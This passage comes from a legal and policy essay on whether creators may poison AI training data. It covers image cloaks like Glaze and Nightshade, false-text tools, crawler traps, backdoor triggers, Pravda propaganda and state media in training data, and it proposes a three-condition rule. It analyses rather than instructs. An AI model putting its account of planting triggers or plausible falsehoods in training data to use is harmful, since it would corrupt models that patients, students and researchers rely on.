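Makers of maps and directories have long added invented entries to their own work to catch copyists. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a telephone company found four of its fictitious listings in a rival's directory. The US Supreme Court mentioned the listings without criticism, but the company lost because copyright didn't protect the facts the rival had taken. A handful of invented listings can serve as evidence while misleading almost nobody, whereas ShieldFont alters far more of a page than anyone needs to prove copying.

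In the early 2000s, record companies hired firms such as Overpeer and MediaDefender to fill file-sharing networks with decoy files that looked like popular songs but contained noise, silence or a repeated fragment. In 2003, people who thought they were downloading Madonna's new album heard her swearing at them instead.

Decoys are the closest precedent for creators who falsify their own pages, because the downloader asked for the file and the rights holder supplied something false in place of its own work. No court is known to have found a plain decoy unlawful. Someone who downloads a decoy notices at once, deletes it and loses only a few minutes. Nonsense from a crawler trap is similarly easy to spot and discard. But Nightshade's pictures and Poison Fountain's errors work only if nobody notices them, so decoys are weaker support for those tools.

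Such a campaign can also harm lawful businesses, as MediaDefender's did. Revision3, an internet television company, used file-sharing technology to distribute its own programmes. MediaDefender had been planting decoys through Revision3's server. When Revision3 closed that route, MediaDefender's computers bombarded the server with connection requests, which knocked Revision3 offline in May 2008. MediaDefender said it hadn't meant to do this.

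### The 2002 bill

Record companies wanted to go further than decoys. In July 2002, Representative Howard Berman introduced the Peer to Peer Piracy Prevention Act, which would have shielded copyright owners from liability for blocking or otherwise impairing the unauthorised sharing of their works on public networks. Critics called it a licence to hack, yet its limits were fairly tight. Copyright owners would have lost the protection if they:

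- altered or deleted files on a file-sharer's computer
- caused economic loss to anyone except the file-sharers concerned
- caused more than $50 of damage to a file-sharer's property each time, leaving aside the shared copies of their own works

They would also have had to tell the Justice Department at least seven days in advance which techniques they planned to use. The bill died in committee.

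The bill's limits are a useful test for Glaze and Nightshade, though it wouldn't have applied to training data. Glaze might meet them, because an imitator who fine-tunes a model on cloaked pictures loses perhaps 20 minutes of computing time. Nightshade would probably fail the second, since every business that uses a poisoned base model can lose money. So even legislators willing to suspend the hacking laws for copyright owners proposed less than a defender of Nightshade needs.

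### Sony BMG's copy protection

In 2005, customers discovered that some music CDs from the record company Sony BMG installed copy-protection software called XCP when played on a Windows computer. The CDs hid XCP so thoroughly that other malicious programs could hide behind it too, and the company's first tool for removing it opened another security hole. Stewart Baker, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, reminded the music industry that "it's your intellectual property – it's not your computer". Sony BMG recalled the discs and settled lawsuits by customers and state governments. In a 2007 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, it agreed to pay customers up to $150 each for repairs.

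Sony BMG was protecting a legitimate right, but that didn't excuse damage to other people's computers. The case was worse than protective poisoning because XCP ran as a program and its victims had paid for the music. A developer who scrapes a picture against the artist's wishes deserves less sympathy than those customers, but a hospital or student who uses the resulting model is in much the same position as the customers.

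### Hacking back

Companies whose files have been stolen sometimes ask for permission to break into the thief's computer, which is called hacking back. Members of Congress introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version passed. The bill would have given these companies a defence to some hacking charges if they notified the FBI first.

One clause would have allowed a company to put tracking code in its own files, so that the code reported its location after an intruder copied it. This is close to poisoning a picture, because the intruder would have carried the code onto his own computer, just as a crawler fetches a poisoned page. But the exemption did not cover code that destroyed data or impaired the essential operation of the intruder's system. A hidden watermark that helps an artist prove copying would fit the idea behind this exemption well,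 while poison that spoils a model probably would not.

In *Virtual Crime, Virtual Deterrence* (2005), the legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that victims who hack back will often hit somebody else, because attackers can easily disguise where they are. Creators who poison public pages don't even choose a target. Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison* warns that poisoned pictures may well end up in models whose developers had creators' consent.

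### Why the right matters

Creators don't need an excuse to restrict access to their work. An illustrator may take down a portfolio or post only tiny, blurred copies, whether or not training on the pictures would be lawful. But anyone who deliberately damages something that belongs to someone else needs an excuse, and "they were infringing my copyright" works only if it is true. If training is lawful, the poisoner has damaged a business for doing something it was entitled to do.

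Julie Cohen, a legal scholar, raised a related objection in *Copyright and the Jurisprudence of Self-Help* (1998). She was concerned that publishers and software companies that enforced their own terms by technical means could override limits that copyright law sets for the public's benefit. Her argument applies to poisoning too, if training turns out to be a use that copyright law allows without permission. Creators can answer that copyright doesn't oblige anyone to supply a convenient copy. This is a good defence of cloaking, but it does little to justify deliberately corrupting what a model learns from other people's pictures.

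### Fair use in the United States

American developers rely on fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on its market.

By July 2025, two lower courts had accepted the fair use defence for generative AI (Verfassungsblog, 2025). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

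In September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, an AI developer that had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, upheld that decision and stressed that ROSS wanted to be a direct competitor and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

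The ruling doesn't settle the question for image generators or chatbots. ROSS's system only returned passages from existing judgments and created no new expression, as Montgomery-Reeves points out. Jahner (2026) notes in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the case also differs from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because headnotes involve relatively little creativity and ROSS competed more directly with the company it copied from.

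The decision gives an illustrator some support, because her pictures are far more creative than headnotes and clients who once hired illustrators now use generators instead. The developer can answer that its model makes new pictures, which ROSS's tool did not do. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use, so other appeals courts may not follow it. For now, an American artist who poisons a picture can't be sure that she is defending a legal right.

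### The European exception

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. Text and data mining means analysing digital material automatically to find things like patterns and trends. Scholars have argued about whether this exception, written before today's AI generators, covers training them. In May 2026, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues urged the EU's highest court to be cautious in the first case to raise the question (*Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*).

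In that case, a Hungarian website publisher called Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles. He still advised that the exception generally allows training. Szpunar (2026) warns in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. The judges have not ruled yet and don't have to agree with him.

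The opinion also helps creators. Google had argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license them for use by chatbots. Szpunar rejected this argument, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). A developer that gets around technical protection or collects from obvious pirate sites doesn't have lawful access, according to the summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026).

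National courts have decided narrower points. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised German song lyrics, and that the exception did not cover this. That month, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The photo agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any took place in the UK. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, which had downloaded one of his pictures while building its dataset.

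### What an opt-out does in law

In the EU, rights holders can opt out of the copying that Article 4 otherwise allows. A developer relying on that article then needs their permission, as the EU Intellectual Property Office's *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025) explains. A separate exception lets research organisations mine works for scientific purposes even after an opt-out, so poison could still affect a university that copied the works lawfully.

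The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect opt-outs. *Copyright & AI* (De Champris, 2026), published on a technology trade association's website, reports that signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to follow robots.txt. The European Commission wants to list other opt-out methods too, but participants disagreed at its first workshop in June 2026, and it postponed the second.

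American law gives robots.txt much less force. Fair use doesn't depend on whether the author objected. In late 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented robots.txt, and compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

Opting out is at least getting simpler. On 30 October 2026, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft said they would honour a single robots.txt rule against training, which an Anthropic employee had drafted, according to News Wire's *Google, OpenAI and Microsoft back one AI training opt-out* (2026). But website owners still depend on the companies to keep their word, as Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. The EU Intellectual Property Office found the same weakness in every opt-out method it compared.

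The self-help argument therefore depends partly on whether the artist opted out. An EU artist has a right to defend if she opted out and a company then used her picture for commercial training. If she never opted out, she may have no such right, because Article 4 probably allowed the training. Even an artist who opted out would have to show that the damage from poisoning was proportionate. Copyright law lets her ask a court for compensation or an order to stop, but it does not address harming the infringer's product.

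### Whether a cloak counts as a lock

Copyright law protects some technical locks, and a cloak might qualify as one. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. If Glaze were such a measure, a company that removed it from an artist's pictures before training could be liable for removing it, perhaps even if the training itself was fair use. Courts disagree about that last point. Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026) report in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims* that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allows claims based on circumvention alone, while the Federal Circuit doesn't.

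An artist would start from the definition quoted in internetcases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward*. A measure controls access if people normally have to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. The artist could argue that her style is part of the work, that a model can't reach it through the cloak, and that only she can authorise the cloak's removal. The statute also counts removing or impairing a measure as circumvention. The measure needn't be strong. In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court protected the encryption on DVDs even though a teenager had helped to break it.

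The developer can answer more simply that anyone can open the picture. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* cites *Hattler v. Ashton*, a 2017 decision in which a California court excluded technologies that let people see a work but restrict copying. Companies accused of ripping music from YouTube now make this argument, since YouTube lets everyone watch. Record labels have brought such a claim against the music generator Suno, according to Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025). Glaze is less like a lock than YouTube's system, because it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the file and only makes the copy less useful for one purpose. The developer probably has the better argument.

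A separate part of section 1201 covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, including the right to control copying. It bans making or supplying tools designed mainly to defeat those measures, but it doesn't ban defeating them. An artist could try to use this ban against the makers of a specialised program like LightShed. It wouldn't help her much against general image software, which removes cloaks about as well but has many other uses.

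Article 6 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive is more promising. It protects technology designed to prevent or restrict acts the rights holder hasn't authorised, and its examples include "encryption, scrambling or other transformation of the work". A cloak plainly transforms the picture, but the measure must also achieve its protective aim, which is doubtful for a cloak that a one-line request can remove.

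The measure must also be proportionate, as the Court of Justice said in *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), a case about game consoles that refused to run other companies' software. Glaze could meet that condition because it changes only the artist's own picture. Nightshade would have trouble, because it is meant to damage a model's ability to depict a concept that the model also learned from other people's pictures. No court is known to have decided whether either tool qualifies.

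In Szpunar's view, someone who gets around technical protection doesn't have lawful access. If a cloak counted as technical protection in the EU, a developer that stripped one might lose the circumvention claim and also be unable to rely on Article 4 at all. That is a fairly bold inference from his opinion, because his examples are paywalls and blocks on scraping, which keep crawlers out, while a cloaked picture is open to everybody. A platform that blocks crawlers therefore gives its artists a much firmer legal position than one that only offers cloaking.

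### Whether a cloak can state an opt-out

A cloak might instead serve as the opt-out itself. According to the law firm Garrigues, the LAION case treats an opt-out as machine-readable if an automated process can detect it and act on it without human interpretation. LightShed's detector recognised nearly every Nightshade picture in its makers' tests, so a machine can find the alteration. A cloak also stays in the picture when someone reposts it on another site, where the artist's robots.txt file has no effect. Metadata is less durable, and de Champris complains that it routinely gets stripped out.

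The arguments against treating a cloak as an opt-out are stronger. Article 4 requires an express reservation, and the makers of these tools design the changes to escape notice. A detector can show that someone altered a picture but not why. An artist may cloak her work to stop imitators but not object to research, or a previous owner of the file may have altered it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that a person should be able to read an opt-out and a system should be able to detect it. A person can't read a cloak, and a system can detect one only if the developer has trained a special detector for it.

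An opt-out written in ordinary language may soon be enough. The Hamburg court held that such a ban on a photo agency's website wasn't machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. But Cornelißen reports that Szpunar thinks terms of use could count if current crawlers can reliably interpret them, and language models have become much better at reading since 2021. Until the Court of Justice decides, an artist who cloaks her pictures should also opt out in robots.txt or, if she can't edit that file, choose a platform that does it for her.

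## Drawing a line between protective and harmful poisoning

An illustrator who cloaks her pictures and a government that floods the web with propaganda can both get material into a model's training data by publishing it and waiting for a crawler to collect it. Any rule that protects the illustrator therefore needs tests that the government would fail. Those tests must rely on facts that a court or platform can establish, such as where the material appeared and what it contained.

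### Propaganda in public archives

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper by developers who filter Russian state propaganda out of their model's training data. The network was apparently meant mainly to flood training data, not to reach human readers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 of the network's articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 English-language ones a year later. The articles are easy to collect because the network has a robots.txt file that admits crawlers and a sitemap that lists its pages.

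An archived page may still never reach a model. When DFRLab gave Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda's articles properly because most are newer than the model's training data. Propaganda can get into a model, but there is no comparable evidence yet that Pravda's has.

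### Training and live search

Much of the alarm about Pravda concerns chatbots that search the web while answering. In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes how researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots the following month and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, almost always in reply to narrow questions that reliable outlets hadn't covered. The researchers blamed the shortage of good sources more than manipulation. The study was small, and both explanations can be true, since a propagandist can choose to publish on topics that nobody else covers.

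Live search also picks up new pages much faster than training does. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own site that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating it. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account, but its title is misleading. The chatbots had looked the page up, since no company collects a page, trains on it and releases the model in a day.

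Businesses use the same weakness to sell things. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, studied a network that places promotional articles for paying clients. That network accounted for 4.5% to 20% of the retrievable pages that nine AI search engines cited, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to it. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four tools cited one invented concept within a week, but that other planted topics mostly had no effect.

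A search company can stop most of the damage from a bad page by blocking its domain, but the damage is much harder to stop once a model has learned from the page. However, creators who falsify text for trainers can't assume that only trainers will collect it, and false text can do harm sooner through live search. An altered drug dose on a ShieldFont page could reach a patient the same day, without passing through any training filter.

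### Whose work and whose site

Creators decide what their own pages contain, so it makes sense to let them alter their own work on sites they control or are allowed to use. Domain and account records usually show who controls a site or is allowed to post there. Poison Fountain is harder to classify because site owners who use it don't write the falsehoods it supplies. They should still be responsible for those falsehoods because they chose to use the service.

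Site ownership alone is a poor test of whether poisoning is protective, because the Pravda network owns its sites and would pass. Material also spreads beyond its owner's site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that users of X attach to misleading posts.

### Opt-outs and warnings

If creators can poison only pages covered by an opt-out, a developer that respects opt-outs can avoid the poison. Old copies of robots.txt can show when a site added its opt-out, and server logs show which crawlers visited anyway, unless a crawler hid its identity. Pravda's sites would fail this test today because they invite crawlers. But the network could pass by adding a rule against training, and would lose only the developers that obey it. The test also doesn't protect a student who downloads a dataset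 from someone who ignored the opt-out.

A warning goes further than an opt-out because it tells developers that the material itself is altered. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes hidden marks that would let developers identify most of the poisoned data, with Glaze and Nightshade among the intended uses. If someone adds the mark after poisoning a picture, its length has to be on the order of

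√d / ε

where d is the number of values that make up the picture and ε is how much the mark may change each one. A picture with four times as many values needs a mark only twice as long, so marking large pictures is feasible.

A creator's willingness to add such a mark is also better evidence of motive than anything the creator says later. If developers leave marked pictures out of training, only someone who wants to damage a model is worse off for having added the mark. An artist protecting her work does take one risk, because a developer could use the mark to find poisoned pictures and remove the poison.

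Warnings in ordinary words are much less reliable. In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers published before peer review). One preprint contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". By April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. False assurances may influence chatbots more than true warnings do. When Germain added "this is not satire" to his hot-dog page, the chatbots seemed to treat it as more credible for a while.

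### Spreading damage and plausible falsehoods

It seems fair to let creators spoil what a developer's model learns from their own work, but not what it learns from other people's. This test would allow Glaze but not Nightshade, at least as their makers intend them to be used. In practice, the difference is one of degree. If a cloaked picture's caption says "oil painting" and doesn't name the artist, the cloaking could also distort what the model learns about oil paintings in general. A strict version of the test would also forbid too much. When reputable news sites block crawlers, they may make a model worse for everyone, yet hardly anyone wants to stop them.

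A ban on plausible falsehoods is easier to apply because a court can examine the material without testing a model. The court would ask whether a reasonable person could believe the statement and be hurt by acting on it. The case for a ban is strongest in medicine, computer security and infrastructure, where one wrong answer can injure somebody. But the purpose of a text isn't always clear from its content. Tang and colleagues found that defenders couldn't stop coordinated promotion by checking content alone, and also needed information about the accounts and platforms behind it.

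Osmanovic Thunström's experiment is a hard case for this test. It exposed a real weakness, and she told Scientific American that her team had consulted physicians and patients to limit the harm (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*). But other researchers cited the fake preprints, and one peer-reviewed journal printed the made-up condition's name. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) used a safer method to test whether AI research assistants would use poisoned datasets. It kept the poisoned data off the public internet and protected the files with a password, although it then needed a special tool to run the experiments. An exemption for research could require similar containment.

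### Triggers, withdrawal and intent

A backdoor does little to protect a creator's work, and it is fairly easy to prove because its trigger is repeated. But some backdoors are harmless. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that researchers have used backdoors to check whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. An artist could plant a phrase that makes a model produce a harmless identifying mark, then use that mark as evidence in court. The test should therefore cover only triggers that make a model behave in ways that could hurt someone.

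Another possible test is whether the creator can withdraw the poison after a mistake or a licensing deal. Almost nobody could pass it, because other people keep copies. The preprint server removed the bixonimania papers, but the condition still appeared in the journal that had cited them. Withdrawal works better as a duty. Anyone who poisons data could be required to keep clean originals and stop serving altered copies when asked.

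Intent seems morally central, but few people announce theirs as openly as Poison Fountain's makers. Serious effects can also occur without any intent to poison a model. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) matched 3.1 million Chinese documents in an open training set to news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64% of the set's Chinese documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained an open model further on 6,400 scripted articles. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time.

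Waight and colleagues compare this influence to data poisoning but believe it has been unintentional so far, because governments wrote the articles to sway people. A rule based on intent would not cover it, yet could punish an angry illustrator whose few poisoned pictures changed nothing. Intent is more useful for setting a penalty than for deciding what to forbid.

### Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth

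A crawler trap can use accurate content. When a bot appears to be ignoring a site's instructions, Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth adds hidden links that lead to a maze of pages an AI model wrote in advance. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes their content as "real and related to scientific facts" but irrelevant to the site. Website owners have to switch the feature on, and the pages carry an instruction for search engines not to index them. When a visitor follows several links into the maze, Cloudflare identifies it as a bot and adds it to a list of known offenders.

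In the same post, however, Cloudflare calls the maze "AI-generated nonsense", and the only check it describes removes malicious code, not factual errors. Language models make mistakes, so some of the text is presumably wrong. But accidental errors in pages about general science are less worrying than errors that someone designed to look correct.

According to Cloudflare's help page *AI Labyrinth*, updated in August 2026, bots that respect no-crawl instructions "will safely ignore this honeypot". The honeypot's links carry a nofollow tag, a signal that crawlers should not follow them. A small archive whose software misses the tag could end up on Cloudflare's list and lose access to many websites at once.

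The help page also says that only bots see the links. Some ways of hiding a link don't hide it from screen readers, and Cloudflare mentions only "attributes and styling", so a screen reader might read the links aloud. The risk is probably small, because a blind reader would get the links only if the software mistook them for a scraper.

AI Labyrinth also shows why a rule shouldn't require a warning on every decoy page. Cloudflare chose decoys because blocking a bot alerts its operator, who then changes tactics. A mandatory label would also alert the operator, defeating one of the least harmful designs available.

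### The tests applied to the seven cases

In the table, "yes" favours the person who withheld or altered the material.

| Case | Own work and site | Opt-out ignored | Warning given | Damage stays with the work | No plausible falsehoods | No trigger | Can be undone | Defensive aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deleting a portfolio | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
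| 2. Cloaking pictures | Yes | Depends | Depends | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| 3. Poisoning one's own pictures | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Yes | Yes | No | Depends |
| 4. Crawler trap with nonsense | Yes | Yes | Depends | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| 5. False code or facts on one's own site | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | No | Yes | No | Depends |
| 6. False material in a shared repository or encyclopedia | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Depends |
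| 7. Backdoor | Depends | Depends | No | No | Depends | No | No | Depends |

The tests mostly agree about deleting a portfolio, cloaking pictures and setting a trap, and they agree almost as much against tampering with shared resources. They conflict over Nightshade, because the artist uses only her own pictures and states nothing false, but the damage reaches other people's work. They also conflict over false code or facts on one's own site, because the writer owns the page but readers may act on the content. A backdoor on the creator's own site, behind an opt-out, passes the two tests that are easiest to check, so a rule has to address triggers directly.

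### A rule with three conditions

A fairly short rule can separate the clear cases. It would allow people to alter or falsify material on three conditions:

1. They use their own work or their own site, and have permission from any platform involved.
2. A machine-readable opt-out already covers the material when they publish it.
3. The material contains no plausible falsehood that could hurt someone who acted on it, and no trigger for harmful behaviour.

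All three conditions are necessary. Without the first, someone could upload Nightshade pictures to a shared photo library, since the pictures state nothing false. Without the second, a developer could check for an objection, find none and still get poisoned data. Without the third, the Pravda network could meet the other two by editing one file, and so could someone who planted a backdoor on their own site.

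Under this rule, Nightshade is lawful for an artist who has opted out. Legislators who find that too generous could add a condition that the damage must not spread beyond the artist's work, but somebody would then have to prove whether it had. Poison Fountain would break the third condition, and so would a health writer who used ShieldFont.

### Disguised crawlers and innocent ones

The rule works best when website owners can tell crawlers apart, which they often can't. If they serve altered pages to everyone, search engines and archives collect them too. If they serve the altered pages only to suspected scrapers, a company that disguises its crawler as an ordinary browser can still get the clean version, while university researchers who identify their crawler honestly may get the poisoned one.

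An opt-out can also be too narrow. A site may block AI companies' own crawlers but allow Common Crawl, which can then collect the poison without violating the opt-out and pass it on to developers. Legislators could require the opt-out to cover every crawler that might reach the altered material, but that would include search engines. This wouldn't matter for a maze, which nobody needs to find through search, but it would remove an illustrator's portfolio from search results.

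Researchers use the same archives to study the web itself. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million state-media articles collected from the FineWeb datasets. In Uyghur, state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data. With so little other text in the language, even a modest amount of poison could distort both a model and a study of its training data.

### Blind readers, satirists and novelists

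A website could meet all three conditions and still harm blind readers. If a font like ShieldFont used obvious nonsense instead of plausible errors, nobody would believe it, but a screen reader would still read the nonsense aloud. The site could send the real text to assistive software, but a crawler's operator could then collect it the same way. Legislators should probably still require sites to send assistive software the real text automatically, even though this makes the protection easier to defeat.

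Satire and fiction need an exemption from the ban on plausible falsehoods. Google's AI Overviews once included advice to eat at least one small rock a day, as Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The advice came from a joke in The Onion, a satirical newspaper that had done nothing wrong. An exemption could cover anyone who shows people and crawlers the same text. This would protect satirists and novelists, but not users of ShieldFont or Poison Fountain, who give crawlers text that human readers don't see.

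Unfortunately, the Pravda network also shows everyone the same text. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes another example, a Texas company's website that Elliott found while investigating the businessman who had registered the company. The site falsely described a real company as having more than 850 employees and six oil-storage hubs around the world, and Elliott briefly feared having missed a major business. A crawler can't tell whether such a page is a joke, a placeholder or a fraud, and a court would have to determine what its author intended. A rule on poisoning could exempt pages that show everyone the same text and leave the dishonest ones to fraud law, but developers would still have to filter out propaganda.

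## Choosing between toleration, restriction and a ban

Legislators who like the three-condition rule still have to compare it with tolerating poisoning, which means leaving it to the general law, and with banning it outright. Toleration makes most sense if creators have no better way to protect themselves, and a ban if it would stop the people who do the most damage. There are good reasons to doubt that a ban would stop them.

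### The case for toleration

Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI-generated images, has 1.5 million registered users and carries tags telling scrapers not to use their work. *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that three people scraped it anyway in August 2026. One, nicknamed Heft, took more than 12 million images and left Cara's founder, the photographer Zhang Jingna, with a server bill of a few thousand dollars. Heft later apologised and took the collection down. A second scraper put Cara's images on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where they stayed up despite many requests to remove them.

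Nightshade's makers argue that creators need poison because opt-out lists are "unverifiable and unenforceable", a description Mihai quotes in *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI*. Fordham IPLJ suggests that Glaze and Nightshade may give artists some peace of mind until regulation gets stricter. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) defends poisoning more broadly, as a rough response to unequal ownership of data and violations of privacy.

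Creators have other remedies. In 2024 Zhang Jingna won a lawsuit against a painter who had based a prize-winning picture on one of her photographs, and by late August 2026 she had raised $70,000 for legal action against Cara's scrapers. Artists can also leave social media sites, and BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) reports that some are doing so. But a lawsuit over one painting is much simpler than one over 12 million scraped images, and many artists rely on the sites where clients find them.

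All of this shows that artists need a remedy, but not that poisoning is one. If some of Cara's images on Hugging Face are poisoned, the person who uploaded them loses nothing. The damage falls on whoever later trains a model on them, who may not know where they came from. Cloaking is a more plausible remedy because it stays in the picture and mostly affects people who try to copy that artist.

Defenders of toleration also say that developers can protect themselves by filtering what they collect or licensing clean work. This is fair to ask of a large company, but a university group often can't afford filters that catch errors in fluent text, and a licence protects it only against the creators it has paid. The group could avoid pages whose owners say they object to training, but toleration lets people poison pages without saying so.

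### Freedom of expression

People may generally publish what they like on their own sites, including things that aren't true. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The leading opinion held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection just because it is false, although the government can still punish fraud, perjury and other lies that cause particular kinds of harm. A ban on all false material aimed at crawlers would therefore face a serious challenge in the United States, but a narrower ban on planting false drug doses would be much easier to defend.

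That opinion also relied on the idea that people can answer false speech with true speech. This works for a satirical article, which anyone can read and correct, but not for ShieldFont, because most readers never see the altered words.

An artist could argue that using Nightshade is itself a protest. Brown Political Review argues that the tools have symbolic value as a way of uniting artists, even when they fail technically. But in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card. It said the government may restrict symbolic conduct to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing a message, if the restriction goes no further than necessary. Protecting users from corrupted models could be such an interest, but forbidding every cloaked picture would probably go further than necessary.

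Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights similarly allows limits on expression that are necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect health or other people's rights. Free expression is therefore a good argument against a blanket ban, but it doesn't require legislators to tolerate backdoors or dangerous falsehoods.

### The case for restriction

Few people openly advocate restriction, but some supporters of protective poisoning already distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable uses. *Data Leverage*, for example, defends public pressure on technology companies but not the poisoning of shared resources. The Australian Federal Police are developing a tool with Monash University, called Silverer, that is meant for people's own photos.

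The main argument for restriction is that the most useful forms of protection are rarely the most dangerous. An illustrator who cloaks her pictures or takes them down gets most of the protection available and does strangers very little harm. Planting false drug doses or hidden triggers in training data does almost nothing to protect anybody's work, so legislators can forbid both without leaving creators much worse off.

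One objection is that ordinary artists won't know the conditions. Software could largely solve this problem. A platform that offers cloaking at upload could switch on an opt-out at the same time, and a program like Nightshade could remind its users to set one before they publish.

Supporters of a ban will object that the rule still allows Nightshade, whose damage spreads to other people's work. The best reply is that one artist can do very little to a common concept in a large model. That reply would fail if thousands of artists agreed to target the same concept, so legislators should be ready to tighten the rule if a campaign of that size appears.

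### Four ways to restrict poisoning

A **safe harbour** protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. US copyright law has one for websites, which generally don't have to pay for their users' infringing uploads if they remove the material after a complaint and meet other requirements. A safe harbour for poisoning could protect creators from prosecution under hacking laws and from claims by developers. An artist who forgot to opt out would lose this protection but wouldn't automatically be guilty of anything. Since a safe harbour only grants protection, legislators would need a separate prohibition for backdoors and dangerous falsehoods. The safe harbour also shouldn't block claims by people who are injured.

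Legislators could require creators to give notice. A general notice that some pictures on a site are altered gives fair warning and, unlike a label on each picture, doesn't reveal which ones. It works badly for pictures reposted elsewhere, because the notice stays on the original site.

Platforms can act fastest, because they can enforce their own terms without going to court. But some platforms sell their users' work to AI companies, which gives them a reason to forbid even harmless cloaks. Platforms also can't control what people publish on their own websites.

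Civil liability would make poisoners pay for the harm they cause. Courts are reluctant to make honest publishers pay for errors. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, and a US appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But someone who plants an error on purpose has a much weaker defence. A large company could also frighten an illustrator into silence by threatening a lawsuit she can't afford to fight. To prevent this, the law could require a developer to prove that it respected her opt-out before suing, and could cap her liability for financial losses.

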